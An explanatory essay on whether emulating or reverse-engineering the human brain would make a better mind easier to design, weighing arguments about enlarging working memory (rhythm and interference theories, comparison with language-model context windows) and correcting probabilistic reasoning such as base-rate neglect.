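# Would emulating or reverse-engineering the human brain make it easier to design a better mind?

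## The question and the two arguments

The human brain is a working example of general intelligence, and researchers have long hoped to learn from it how to build another. Some want to achieve whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running the result as software that behaves as the original would. Others want to reverse-engineer the brain, which means learning what its parts compute, and why that works, well enough to rebuild the functions in another form. Nobody has yet done either for a human being. The question is how hard it would be, if somebody did, to then design a mind that works better than a human one.

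Some writers expect a copy of the human brain to be easy to turn into a better mind. They think it would be enough to give the copy more working memory (the small amount of information a person can hold and manipulate at once) and correct the way it handles probability. Others reply that engineers usually replace biological designs rather than improve them, as they did when they built aeroplanes with fixed wings instead of flapping ones, so a map of the brain might not teach the designers of a better mind very much.

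The answer affects two practical matters. One is how fast minds could improve once people have copied or understood one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) breaks the case for an intelligence explosion into three steps: people build human-level AI, somebody soon extends it to AI more intelligent than any human, and each system then designs a better successor. If a brain in software is easy to improve, the second step could take a few years or less. If it is hard to improve, emulations might stay at the human level until somebody finds another route.

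The other question is whether brain research speeds up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it would, because a project to emulate a whole brain would first have to produce partial emulations, such as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and AI developers would use those long before anyone emulated a person. Nick Bostrom expected a similar spillover in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). By contrast, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) roughly estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The two posts disagree less than they seem to, because the estimate averages over good and bad outcomes for a small addition to the world's neuroscience, while the warning is about a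 project that makes real progress.

### Copying a brain, understanding it, and doing without it

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of the mind. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), it requires a database of the brain's low-level details and the local rules that determine how each part's state changes from one moment to the next. A system has a state x that changes by x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if its outputs match closely enough, but emulates it only if it also runs on the same f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states.

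For a brain, f consists of an enormous number of small rules about cells and synapses. Someone who has measured all these rules can emulate the brain without knowing what any of them is for. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that people might learn everything about the parts and their interactions and still not see how these produce intelligence.

Reverse-engineering would supply that missing explanation. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, illustrates the difference with two imagined pieces of source code. The code for an emulation built without understanding would be a very long list of parts, with entries stating that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain kind of synapse. Code written by people who understood the brain would look more like a complicated machine-learning project, with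 readable learning algorithms and variables called "value function" or "prediction error vector". Only the contents of one person's memory and beliefs would still be a mass of unreadable numbers.

De novo AI requires neither the scan nor the explanation. Its designers may borrow an idea or two from neuroscience, but they do not set out to copy a brain. Designers of brain-inspired AI (often called "neuromorphic" in older texts) borrow more, using the brain's principles or structures but leaving out most of the biological detail.

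People disagree about whether anyone could in practice build an emulation without understanding the brain. In a passage of *Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, the economist Robin Hanson argues that evolution shaped the brain to process signals robustly. The variables that carry signals should therefore be separate from the rest of the cell's chemistry, as they are in eyes and ears, for which engineers have already built working substitutes. On this view, modeling each cell's signal processing would be enough to model the whole brain's.

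Byrnes answers with cases in which this proved very hard. When young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow. That function can be described in one sentence, but building a model that produces the pulses from the properties of the cells took some twenty years, because the cells turned out to communicate by chemicals released from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to reproduce, and a team without that knowledge could not tell which discrepancies in its model mattered.

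Hanson allows up to a thousand years for learning enough about cells, so he and Byrnes could both be right about what is possible. They disagree about the order of events. Hanson thinks we could run minds that nobody can explain, while Byrnes thinks the explanation has to come first, so we would already understand much of an emulation's design by the time it arrived. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is blunter about copying without understanding, saying that the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating a chip transistor by transistor.

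### The improvement argument

The argument that access to the brain's algorithms would reveal easy changes that make a better mind has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The human mind falls well short of the best mind that could exist.
2. Part of the shortfall comes from limits, such as the size of the skull or the brain's energy supply, that software does not share.
3. Someone with access to the brain's algorithms can find changes that lift those limits, cheaply and without spoiling the rest.
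4. So access to the brain's algorithms makes a better mind easy to design.

The first two premises have respectable support. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, seven orders of magnitude below the clock rate of a modern processor. It also notes that the skull and the body's metabolism limit how many neurons a brain can have. Some critics object that the world is too unpredictable for much more intelligence to be useful. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that unpredictability limits what intelligence can achieve, but points out that this gives no reason to think humans are anywhere near the limit.

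The published version of the working-memory example is weaker than the debate suggests. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information and says that better hardware will let digital minds have larger working memories. He is describing digital minds in general, and he names no edit to an emulated brain that would enlarge its working memory. He does say that experimenters could easily try adding neurons to a cortical area in an emulation, or making the neurons there more or less excitable, and see what happens.

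Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra parallel hardware could act as something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running at once. The hardware might do little for a mind's speed, because the part of a task that can't run in parallel limits the gain. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n). With f at 0.9, even unlimited processors give only a tenfold gain.

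On probability, too, Sotala's text is close to the popular example but doesn't quite match it. People asked how much a company will grow in five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. Sotala proposes that a digital mind might edit the heuristic responsible, and that an emulated person might try to rewrite their own biases. His closest discussion of probability itself is about overconfidence. More intelligent people are less overconfident, which he takes as a sign that limited computing capacity causes some of the error.

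Premise 3 is the most open to attack, and Sotala's own paper gives reasons to doubt it. A mind that wants to modify itself must understand its architecture well enough to know which changes make sense. Sotala expects this to be harder for emulations than for AI designed to be legible, especially if emulation arrives before neuroscience has explained the brain. His fallback is to make thousands or millions of copies, alter each one, test them over long periods and keep the few that improve. This trial and error could work without any theory, but it would be slower than the phrase "more working memory" suggests, and people disagree about how far an emulation would tolerate such changes.

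Chalmers questions the same premise for a different reason. He argues that a way of making human-level AI will lead beyond human level only if it is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level minds, but there is no obvious way to improve it so that it makes more intelligent ones. Emulation has the same problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful one, and a perfectly faithful copy of an average person thinks like an average person. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because improving the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process should yield a more capable system.

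He still thinks emulation would help. People might modify the emulations, study them to learn how cognition works, or run emulated researchers on fast hardware until they found an extendible method. The last possibility doesn't support the improvement argument, because fast researchers would be useful even if nobody learned anything from the design of their brains.

Chalmers also raises a more basic objection, that humans may be at a local maximum, with no easy path from minds like theirs to better ones. He finds this implausible but does not argue the point at length. If it were true, premise 3 would fail even for someone who understood the brain completely.

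### The replacement argument

The opposing claim is that engineers do better by discarding a biological design and solving the problem their own way.

1. Evolution built the brain under limits of chemistry, growth and energy that engineers do not face.
2. Engineers free of such limits usually do better with a design of their own than with a refined copy of the biological one.
3. To find their own design, they need little knowledge of how the biological one works.
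4. So a map or a working copy of the brain would do little to help people design a better mind.

Like the improvement argument, this one starts from the premise that evolution worked under constraints that software escapes. The two sides disagree about whether to remove those constraints from the old design or to start again. Sotala, whose paper supplies material for both, points out that AI designers can use any algorithm that works, whether or not a brain could run it. He cites estimates of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second for emulating a brain in real time, against figures as low as 10¹¹ and 10¹⁴ for running a mind of some other design. These are old guesses, and they show only how much more efficient people thought another design might be.

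*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the case more firmly. It argues that chemistry restricts which learning algorithms a brain can use, that much of the brain's computation serves functions unrelated to abstract thought, and that a faithful copy would reproduce that wasted computation. The post concludes that purpose-built AI would far outperform emulations and be easier to improve.

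Premise 3 is the weakest part of this argument. An engineer can discard a biological mechanism and still learn from biology by keeping the principle behind it. In The Conversation's article, Bostrom says researchers had already learned by 2014 that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement, and handles perception in a hierarchy. He thought a few more such principles might be enough for brain-inspired AI. Premise 3 can therefore be false of many machines even if premise 2 is true of every machine ever built.

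The two conclusions are also partly compatible. An emulated brain might be easy to improve and still be inferior to a mind designed from scratch. The improvement argument would then be correct but have little practical importance.

### How intelligible is intelligence?

Much of the disagreement depends on what sort of thing general intelligence is. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask to what extent efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and to what extent they must be a collection of special-case solutions. They call this the intelligibility of intelligence. To illustrate the first extreme, they cite the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming before the big project.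 For the second, they cite the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the mind to a Swiss army knife of separate tools that evolution added as the need arose.

If intelligence is highly intelligible, Salamon and colleagues expect neuroscientists to understand why the brain works before they can copy one in full, so brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation. It would come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and superhuman AI would then have a large advantage over humans in designing still better algorithms. If intelligence is a pile of tricks, they expect gradual progress that relies on opaque systems. Developers would copy heuristics from the brain because repeating evolution's search would take too much computation.

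Whether intelligence consists of many separate tricks or a few principles affects both arguments. If it consists of many tricks, the brain is most valuable to copy but hardest to improve, since every further gain needs a new trick. If a few principles suffice, someone who learns them from the brain can see what to change, but others may find the same principles without studying a brain. The improvement argument is strongest somewhere in between, if the principles are simple to state but very hard to discover, because designers could not then easily do without the brain as a guide.

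Salamon and colleagues first look at theory to judge which extreme is closer to the truth. With unlimited computing power, a general-purpose learning algorithm written in 100 lines of Python can eventually predict any data source as well as any computable rival. This favors simplicity, but they concede that it does not settle whether an efficient general algorithm exists, or whether it would be simple.

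Their biological evidence begins with brain size, which correlates with ability among humans, among rats and across species. If more of the same tissue makes a cleverer animal, the design must be fairly general. A telephone directory lacks this generality, because no simple edit to the first half will generate the numbers in the second. The inference is reasonable but loose, because the correlation does not show whether a bigger brain has more copies of one circuit or more kinds of circuit.

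Salamon and colleagues' other main evidence is convergent evolution. Octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates all developed complex learning separately, which suggests that evolution could reach it fairly easily from the flatworm-like ancestor that humans share with the octopus. It is weaker evidence about the further step to human-level thought. On the other side, they mention that nervous systems may have needed a coincidence so unlikely that it never happens on most worlds with life.

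They found AI's record mixed. Some progress had come from general ideas, such as Bayesian decision networks, which represent how uncertain facts bear on one another and on a choice. Other progress had come from special tricks, such as Google's PageRank. Overall, they concluded that the evidence "weakly" favours intelligibility, but called this conclusion extremely preliminary. The part about AI is now the most dated, since in 2010 they could still write that human brains far outperform AI programs at visual processing.

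## Enlarging working memory

More working memory is probably the seemingly easy improvement that people suggest most often. Sotala points out that giving an emulated brain more RAM would not enlarge its working memory, even though every program on an ordinary computer can use an added memory chip. The limit probably comes from how the brain's networks are organised, and a faithful simulation reproduces that organisation. An engineer would have to change the simulated brain itself, and would first need to know what sets the limit.

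### How much people can hold

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller reviewed evidence that people can remember about seven chunks of information (recounted in Cowan 2001, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*). Miller meant the number as a rough estimate and was more interested in how people get around the limit by grouping items. For example, the twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" become four chunks for someone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan defines a chunk as a set of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use.

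To count chunks, experimenters have to stop people from forming bigger ones. They can show a large array of items too briefly for anyone to rehearse it, or have people repeat a single word while the items appear. They can also look for the number of items at which people suddenly become slower and less accurate. These methods give an average of three to five chunks, and Cowan's estimate is about four.

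Some researchers still defend a higher number. *A balancing act of the brain* proposes that adults usually work with four or five items but have a reserve that takes them up to about seven. Others doubt that there is a fixed number. One rival view that Cowan lists is that unrehearsed memories fade with time, however few there are. If that is correct, an engineer would need to slow the fading rather than enlarge the store.

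People with more working memory tend to reason better. In *Working Memory Capacity and Fluid Intelligence Are Strongly Related Constructs*, Kane, Hambrick and Conway (2005) estimated a correlation of 0.72 between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They were replying to Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, whose estimate was about 0.48. The two abilities share about half of their variation on the higher estimate and less than a quarter on the lower one, as calculated by squaring the correlations.

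Neither figure shows that a larger working memory would make someone more intelligent. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training and found that people improved at tasks like the ones they had practised, but with no convincing gain in intelligence. This is weak evidence against enlarging working memory, since the training may have taught people tricks without increasing their capacity. A more serious worry is that the correlation may have another cause. Sotala cites a hypothesis that people with a high capacity are better at telling relevant information from irrelevant. If that explains the correlation, extra storage would do little for a mind that filled it with irrelevant information.

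Sotala still expects a larger working memory to be valuable. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that when people imagine how a situation will unfold, they use about three causal factors and six steps. Klein suspects that working memory sets this limit. A mind without this limit could run much more detailed simulations in its head, like the computer models with thousands of variables that people already use.

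### Successive cycles within a slow rhythm

*What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* describes the cause of the limit as an open question. Candidates include decay, scarce cognitive resources and interference between memories. In one of the more precise proposals, the neuroscientists John Lisman and Marco Idiart suggested in 1995 that the brain keeps several items active by cycling through them.

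1. The neurons that represent the first item fire together during one cycle of a fast rhythm, called gamma, at around 40 cycles a second (40 Hz).
2. The neurons for the second item fire in the next fast cycle, and so on through the list.
3. Firing leaves each neuron temporarily easier to excite. According to *Mechanistic role of alpha oscillations in a computational model of working memory*, this effect peaks about 120 milliseconds later.
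4. A slower rhythm, called theta, then begins its next cycle, and the same neurons fire again in the same order, which refreshes the list.

The number of items is therefore the number of fast cycles that fit into one slow cycle. With a fast rhythm of 40 Hz and a slow one of 6 Hz, this is 40/6, or about 6.7, close to Miller's seven.

Reaction times give the theory some support. When people are asked whether a digit was on a list they have just seen, each extra item adds roughly 35 milliseconds to their response time, about the length of one gamma cycle. *A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* reports a similar figure of 37 milliseconds, or 27 Hz. At that rate, three to six items fit in a slow cycle, which is closer to Cowan's four than to Miller's seven.

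The frequency ranges are wide enough, though, that it is easy to get a ratio matching Miller's number. *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* gives 3–8 Hz for theta and 30–80 Hz for gamma, so the ratio could be anything from about 4 to 27. It also cautions that the match may be only numerical.

A better test is to change one of the rhythms and see whether capacity changes. Vosskuhl, Huster and Herrmann (2015), in *Increase in short-term memory capacity induced by down-regulating individual theta frequency*, tried this on 33 volunteers. They measured each person's rhythms, then applied a weak alternating current, slightly slower than the person's own theta, through the scalps of 17 volunteers and gave the other 16 a sham treatment. For a person with rhythms of 42 and 7 Hz, the theory predicts a capacity of six, which a current at 6 Hz should raise to seven.

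During the stimulation, the treated group recalled longer lists of digits than the sham group (p = 0.033). They did no better at repeating the digits backwards, which requires rearranging the list as well as storing it. The study was small, and Vosskuhl and colleagues could not check directly that theta had slowed, because electrical interference prevented them from recording brain activity while the current was on. If the result is right, it provides only half of what the improvement argument needs, because extra storage is of little benefit to a mind that can't do more with what it stores.

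If the theory is true, an engineer could try to double an emulated brain's capacity by halving the slow rhythm to 3 Hz. Each item would then wait about 333 milliseconds for its next refresh instead of 167, by which time the extra excitability might have faded, so the neurons' membranes would need changing too. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which offers its own version of the theory, also argues that a longer replay period has a drawback for the brain. Running the whole emulation faster would not increase capacity, because both rhythms would speed up together and their ratio would stay the same.

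Doubling the fast rhythm to 80 Hz has a different drawback. It would halve the time each item's neurons have to fire and fall silent again, from 25 milliseconds to 12.5. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* mentions a suggestion that complex items need longer cycles, so the faster rhythm might carry only simple ones. Other parts of the brain also use these rhythms, and the engineer would have to find out which parts depended on the old timing.

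### Interference in a shared network

In *A flexible model of working memory*, Bouchacourt and Buschman (2018) try to explain how people can hold almost anything in mind, including things they have never seen before. A network trained to remember particular items can't do this. Their simulation has eight sensory networks of 512 neurons each, all connected at random to one shared network of 1,024 neurons. Because the connections are random, the network doesn't have to be trained for any particular content.

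When an item appears for a tenth of a second, it activates some neurons in one sensory network. These excite a random subset of the shared neurons, which excite the sensory neurons back, and this loop keeps them active after the item disappears. A second item does the same through another sensory network, but it uses some of the same shared neurons as the first. The model also balances excitation with inhibition, so each new item partly suppresses the neurons that hold the others. As items accumulate, the loops weaken and the memories become less precise. When a loop becomes too weak to sustain itself, its item is forgotten. In one sample run, the network received seven items and kept four.

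In *Working Memory*, a commentary on the full version of the model, Adam and Serences (2019) note that the items compete only in the shared network. The model therefore predicts that a colour and an orientation will interfere with each other even though different sensory networks represent them.

Bouchacourt and Buschman tried strengthening the connections by various amounts so that the loops would survive, but found no strength that removed the limit without causing false memories, in which a sensory network began to hold an item despite receiving no input. An engineer could instead give each type of content its own store. This would stop the interference, but the mind could then hold only the types of content that somebody had provided for. A larger shared network might also help, since the items would overlap less, but the engineer would have to connect it to everything the old one served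 and rebalance its excitation and inhibition.

Other work suggests this balancing could be difficult. *Neural Dynamics of Attentional Cross-Modality Control* describes a network model by Bick and Rabinovich in which the inhibition needed to recall items in the right order grows exponentially with the number of items.

Experiments on people also point to interference, though of a slightly different kind. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) tested people on word lists and found that they made more errors on longer lists. In most errors, they chose another word from the same list, and they very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. They remembered which words they had seen but not where each one went. If Oberauer is right, room for more items would help little without a better way to keep track of where each one belongs.

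The rhythm theory and the interference theory imply different changes to the brain. Adding neurons to an area of an emulated cortex, as Bostrom suggests, would be a sensible experiment if interference is the cause, but would probably achieve little if the limit is a ratio of two frequencies. Both mechanisms could also operate at once. An engineer with a complete emulation but no theory would have to rely on trial and error.

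### Is human memory just badly designed?

In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that human memory is a poor design that evolution could not replace. The title is an engineer's word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. A computer stores each piece of information at a known address and can return it exactly, whereas people retrieve memories through cues, such as the place they are in or what they were just thinking about. Relying on cues makes recall quick when the cues are good, but it also causes people to mix up similar events and forget where they left their keys.

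Marcus attributes the design of human memory to evolution, which can only modify what an animal's ancestors already had. The human spine is poorly suited to standing upright for the same reason, since it was adapted from the spine of a four-legged animal. He thinks a better memory would store everything by address and add a search by cues on top, as internet search engines do.

His main complaint is about retrieval from long-term memory, but the remedy would also work for the interference problem. Bouchacourt and Buschman's claim that flexibility necessarily limits capacity applies only to networks with the random, balanced connections they describe. A memory with addresses can hold any content without overlap, so it can be both flexible and large.

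Some psychologists think human memory is better adapted than Marcus allows. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, counted how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, speech to children and email. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear again, and the curve resembled the one for human forgetting. This suggests that letting old, unused items fade is a good way to keep available what a person is likely to need. The finding supports the usefulness of forgetting, but it gives no reason to think that four chunks is the right number to hold at once.

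To add Marcus's addressed store to an emulated brain, engineers would have to build a translator between the store and the overlapping patterns of activity that the rest of the brain uses to communicate. They would also have to teach the brain when to use the store. This would replace the brain's working memory with an engineer's design, which is what the replacement argument supports.

### Why evolution has not enlarged it already

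In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for ideas like this, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. If a change would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved it? Evolution has produced brains that no engineer can match, so if we can't answer this question, the change probably has a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three types of answer.

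**Changed tradeoffs.** A larger working memory may have required more energy than our ancestors could spare, but we may now have enough. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. Because food is now plentiful, Bostrom and Sandberg approve in principle of an intervention that gives people more mental energy. An emulation would escape these metabolic limits more completely than any human could.

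This applies to working memory only if a shortage of energy keeps it small. In the interference model, the limit comes from the connections, so more energy would not raise it. A more promising version concerns attention. Our ancestors needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, which someone absorbed in eight ideas at once might have failed to do. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that better abstract thinking might be worth having even if it left less cortex for smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. An emulation working at a desk could do without some of these abilities, but it would be giving them up in exchange for the improvement.

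**Value discordance** means that people may want something that evolution did not favour. Contraception, for example, is an obvious improvement by human standards even though it reduces reproduction. Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone proposing to enhance mathematical ability on these grounds must be able to name a plausible way in which having more of it would have reduced survival or reproduction. Otherwise the unknown drawback might be one we would mind too. Value discordance is a weak explanation for the limits of working memory. Holding more in mind would presumably have helped our ancestors to track prey and remember who owed them a favour, so evolution should have favoured it too. Perhaps people with more to consider would have acted too slowly, but that is a guess.

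**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution may have been unable to make the change. It could not have grown silicon chips in the skull, so Marcus's addressed memory passes the test easily. But Bostrom and Sandberg add that evolution must have been unable to produce the same result by any other method. People already differ in working-memory capacity, so if those differences are partly genetic, evolution had larger capacities to select from. Its inability to grow chips can't explain why the average did not rise from four items to five.

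Evolution can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. The human appendix may be an example, because a smaller one is more prone to infection, so evolution can't shrink it away gradually. Under the rhythm theory, working memory might be another. A slower theta rhythm could lose items unless the neurons also stayed excitable for longer, so both changes would have had to evolve at about the same time. Somebody editing an emulation could make them together.

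Finally, evolution may not have had enough time. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a gene with a 0.1% advantage takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. If an extra chunk of working memory helped only slightly, the genes for it might still be spreading. A larger working memory could therefore pass the challenge, especially in software. Whether a particular change passes depends on why working memory is limited, which nobody has established.

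### Could a small memory help people learn?

Some researchers have proposed that limited working memory has a hidden benefit of the kind the challenge warns about. The psychologist Elissa Newport suggested in 1990 that children learn languages better than adults because they can take in only small pieces at a time, which makes the parts of words and sentences easier to find. Elman (1993) tested a similar idea in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* by training a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language. The network failed when it faced complex sentences with a full memory from the start, but succeeded when Elman wiped its memory every few words at first and then gradually let it remember for longer.

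Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, repeated Elman's work and found the opposite. Their networks learned well from the full language at once, and starting small tended to make the results worse, particularly when the sentences also carried realistic clues from meaning. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's networks had failed to learn the full language because of his training settings.

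The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued that a small working memory can help people detect correlations. In small samples, the correlation between two things usually looks stronger than it really is, so someone who considers only about seven examples at a time should notice real correlations sooner. In experiments, he and his colleagues found that people with smaller memory spans detected correlations better. Juslin and Olsson (2005) objected that small samples also produce correlations where none exist. Once they counted these false alarms, the advantage of a small sample disappeared.

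The evidence for a benefit is therefore thin. Even if the benefit is real, it mostly applies while a mind is learning its first language or its first patterns. An emulation of an adult would already have learned these, so its operators could then enlarge its working memory.

### The context windows of language models

AI developers have already enlarged the context window, a feature of language models that people often compare to working memory. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text, and its context window is the amount of text it can take into account while doing so, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019. In 2024, Google announced a window of a million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, almost a thousand times as many.

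Most of these models use an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, which works like a search request, and compares it with a key computed for every earlier token. Earlier tokens whose keys match the query better contribute more to the prediction. A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons each time the model performs the operation, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. This comes to about half a million comparisons for a thousand tokens and about 500 billion for a million tokens.

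The model also has to store the keys and their values for as long as it may need them. This storage grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but it is large. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 two-byte numbers. That comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, so a million tokens would need about 328 gigabytes, more than the model's parameters.

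Developers made longer context windows practical partly by organising the calculation better. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes attention in blocks without storing the full table of comparisons. The computer memory it needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, though the number of comparisons still grows with the square of that length.

Another obstacle was that models performed badly at positions beyond those in their training data. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, solved this by scaling down the position numbers of a long text to fit the range used in training, so that token 4,000 might count as position 2,000. After at most 1,000 more training steps, models with windows of 2,048 tokens could use up to 32,768. This is very close to the easy improvement that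 people imagine for the brain. It was easy because the researchers knew the exact formula the model used to represent position, and they still had to retrain the model a little afterwards.

A model can accept a long text without using it well. Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words, so that the model could not find it just by matching vocabulary. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the text grew longer, even on simple tasks such as copying out a list of repeated words. The models did worse still when the text contained passages that resembled the right answer but were wrong.

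Newer models are much better at using long texts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of telling apart eight similar items hidden in a million tokens of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier, had scored 18.5%. The size of a model's context window had therefore been a poor guide to how much text the model could use, and developers had to improve the two separately.

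*The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* lists five features that the main theories of working memory share, and a context window has some of them.

| Feature of human working memory | In a context window |
|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Yes, but the limit is thousands of times larger |
| Combines storage with processing | Partly: a model can write out intermediate steps and read them again |
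| Attention plays a central part | Yes, though attention here is a mathematical operation |
| Rapid forgetting of whatever is unattended | No: the stored tokens stay until somebody removes them |
| Long-term memory both helps and interferes | Yes: what the model learned in training affects how it reads the text |

The window is more like a pile of papers on a desk than the few things a person can think about at once. A model may also have a narrower limit inside the window. Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT the n-back task, in which the subject must say whether each item matches the one n places earlier. ChatGPT did worse as n rose, much as people do. The comparison is shaky, because Cowan excludes this task from his measurements of pure capacity on the ground that constantly updating the list also takes up capacity. Hu and Lewis tested other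 language models on the same task and found that some failures came from models misunderstanding the instructions.

The context window is close to the memory that Marcus wanted. The model stores each token separately, so none overwrites another, and it searches them by cue. Yet the 2025 tests still found interference, because similar passages compete during retrieval. Separate storage removes the overlap that Bouchacourt and Buschman describe, but the model still has to pick the right item from everything it holds, which gets harder as the store grows. A brain with an enlarged working memory would probably have the same difficulty.

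## Correcting how people reason about probability

The other popular suggestion is to correct how people reason about probability. Bayes' rule, known since the eighteenth century, gives exactly how much new evidence should change a belief, whereas an engineer who wants to enlarge working memory has to guess how large it should be. The open questions are why people depart from the rule and whether anyone could easily change that.

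### The screening problem

Psychologists often illustrate the error with a question about breast cancer. Among forty-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have the disease. The mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Bayes' rule divides the chance of a true positive by the chance of any positive:

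p(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

The answer is low because healthy women outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1, so most positive results come from healthy women. In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) asked American doctors a similar question while studying how they decide whether to order a biopsy. About 95 out of 100 answered between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, because the doctors seem to have ignored how rare the disease was.

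Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, asked people to write down their working on problems like this one. Some people gave the detection rate, 80%, as the answer. Others subtracted the false-positive rate from it, which gives 70.4%. Either method could explain what Eddy's doctors said. The most common mistake was to multiply only the prevalence by the detection rate, which gives 0.8%. That method uses the base rate but leaves out the false positives, so people who get these problems wrong do not all need the same correction.

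Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought the form of the numbers caused the error. They restated the problem as counts of people, now usually called natural frequencies. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the other 990, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer. The answer is the same, but it takes only one addition and one division, because the counts already include the base rate.

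They gave 15 such problems to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. An answer counted as Bayesian only if the number was right and the written working showed a valid method. 16% of answers were Bayesian when the problems used percentages, and 46% were when they used natural frequencies. Shorter versions of the problems, which left out the separate error rates, raised these figures to 28% and 50%. Frequencies also helped doctors, 46% of whose answers were Bayesian in that format (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999).

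In a further experiment, phrases about groups, such as "1% of women", produced no more Bayesian answers than statements about a single woman's chances, since the arithmetic is just as long. The Salzburg students may also have been better at these problems than most people. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the research in 2017 and found that people solved 4% of the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, a large improvement that still left about three quarters unsolved.

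Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the effect to how animals learn. A doctor in a society without writing would meet patients one at a time and remember how many with a given symptom turned out to be ill. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. In their view, people already have a roughly Bayesian method, but it fails on percentages as a pocket calculator would fail on binary numbers. This explanation would also answer the evolutionary optimality challenge, since evolution has had no time to prepare anyone for percentages.

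### Faulty shortcuts or good approximations?

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a less flattering explanation, which is that people judge probabilities with heuristics, quick rules that often work but sometimes fail badly. One such rule is to judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a stereotype. A woman with a positive mammogram resembles a cancer patient, so people conclude that she probably is one, without considering how rare cancer is. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky wrote that man "is not Bayesian at all". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage object that after two decades nobody had defined the resemblance rule precisely enough to test it. But the two camps agree on more of the evidence than this suggests. Navarrete and Mandel's *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2016) points out that Kahneman and Tversky had themselves noticed that people reason better with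 frequencies.

If the mind uses faulty shortcuts, the improvement argument looks strong. An engineer would find the shortcut in the emulated brain and replace it with Bayes' rule, which takes a few lines of code for the screening problem.

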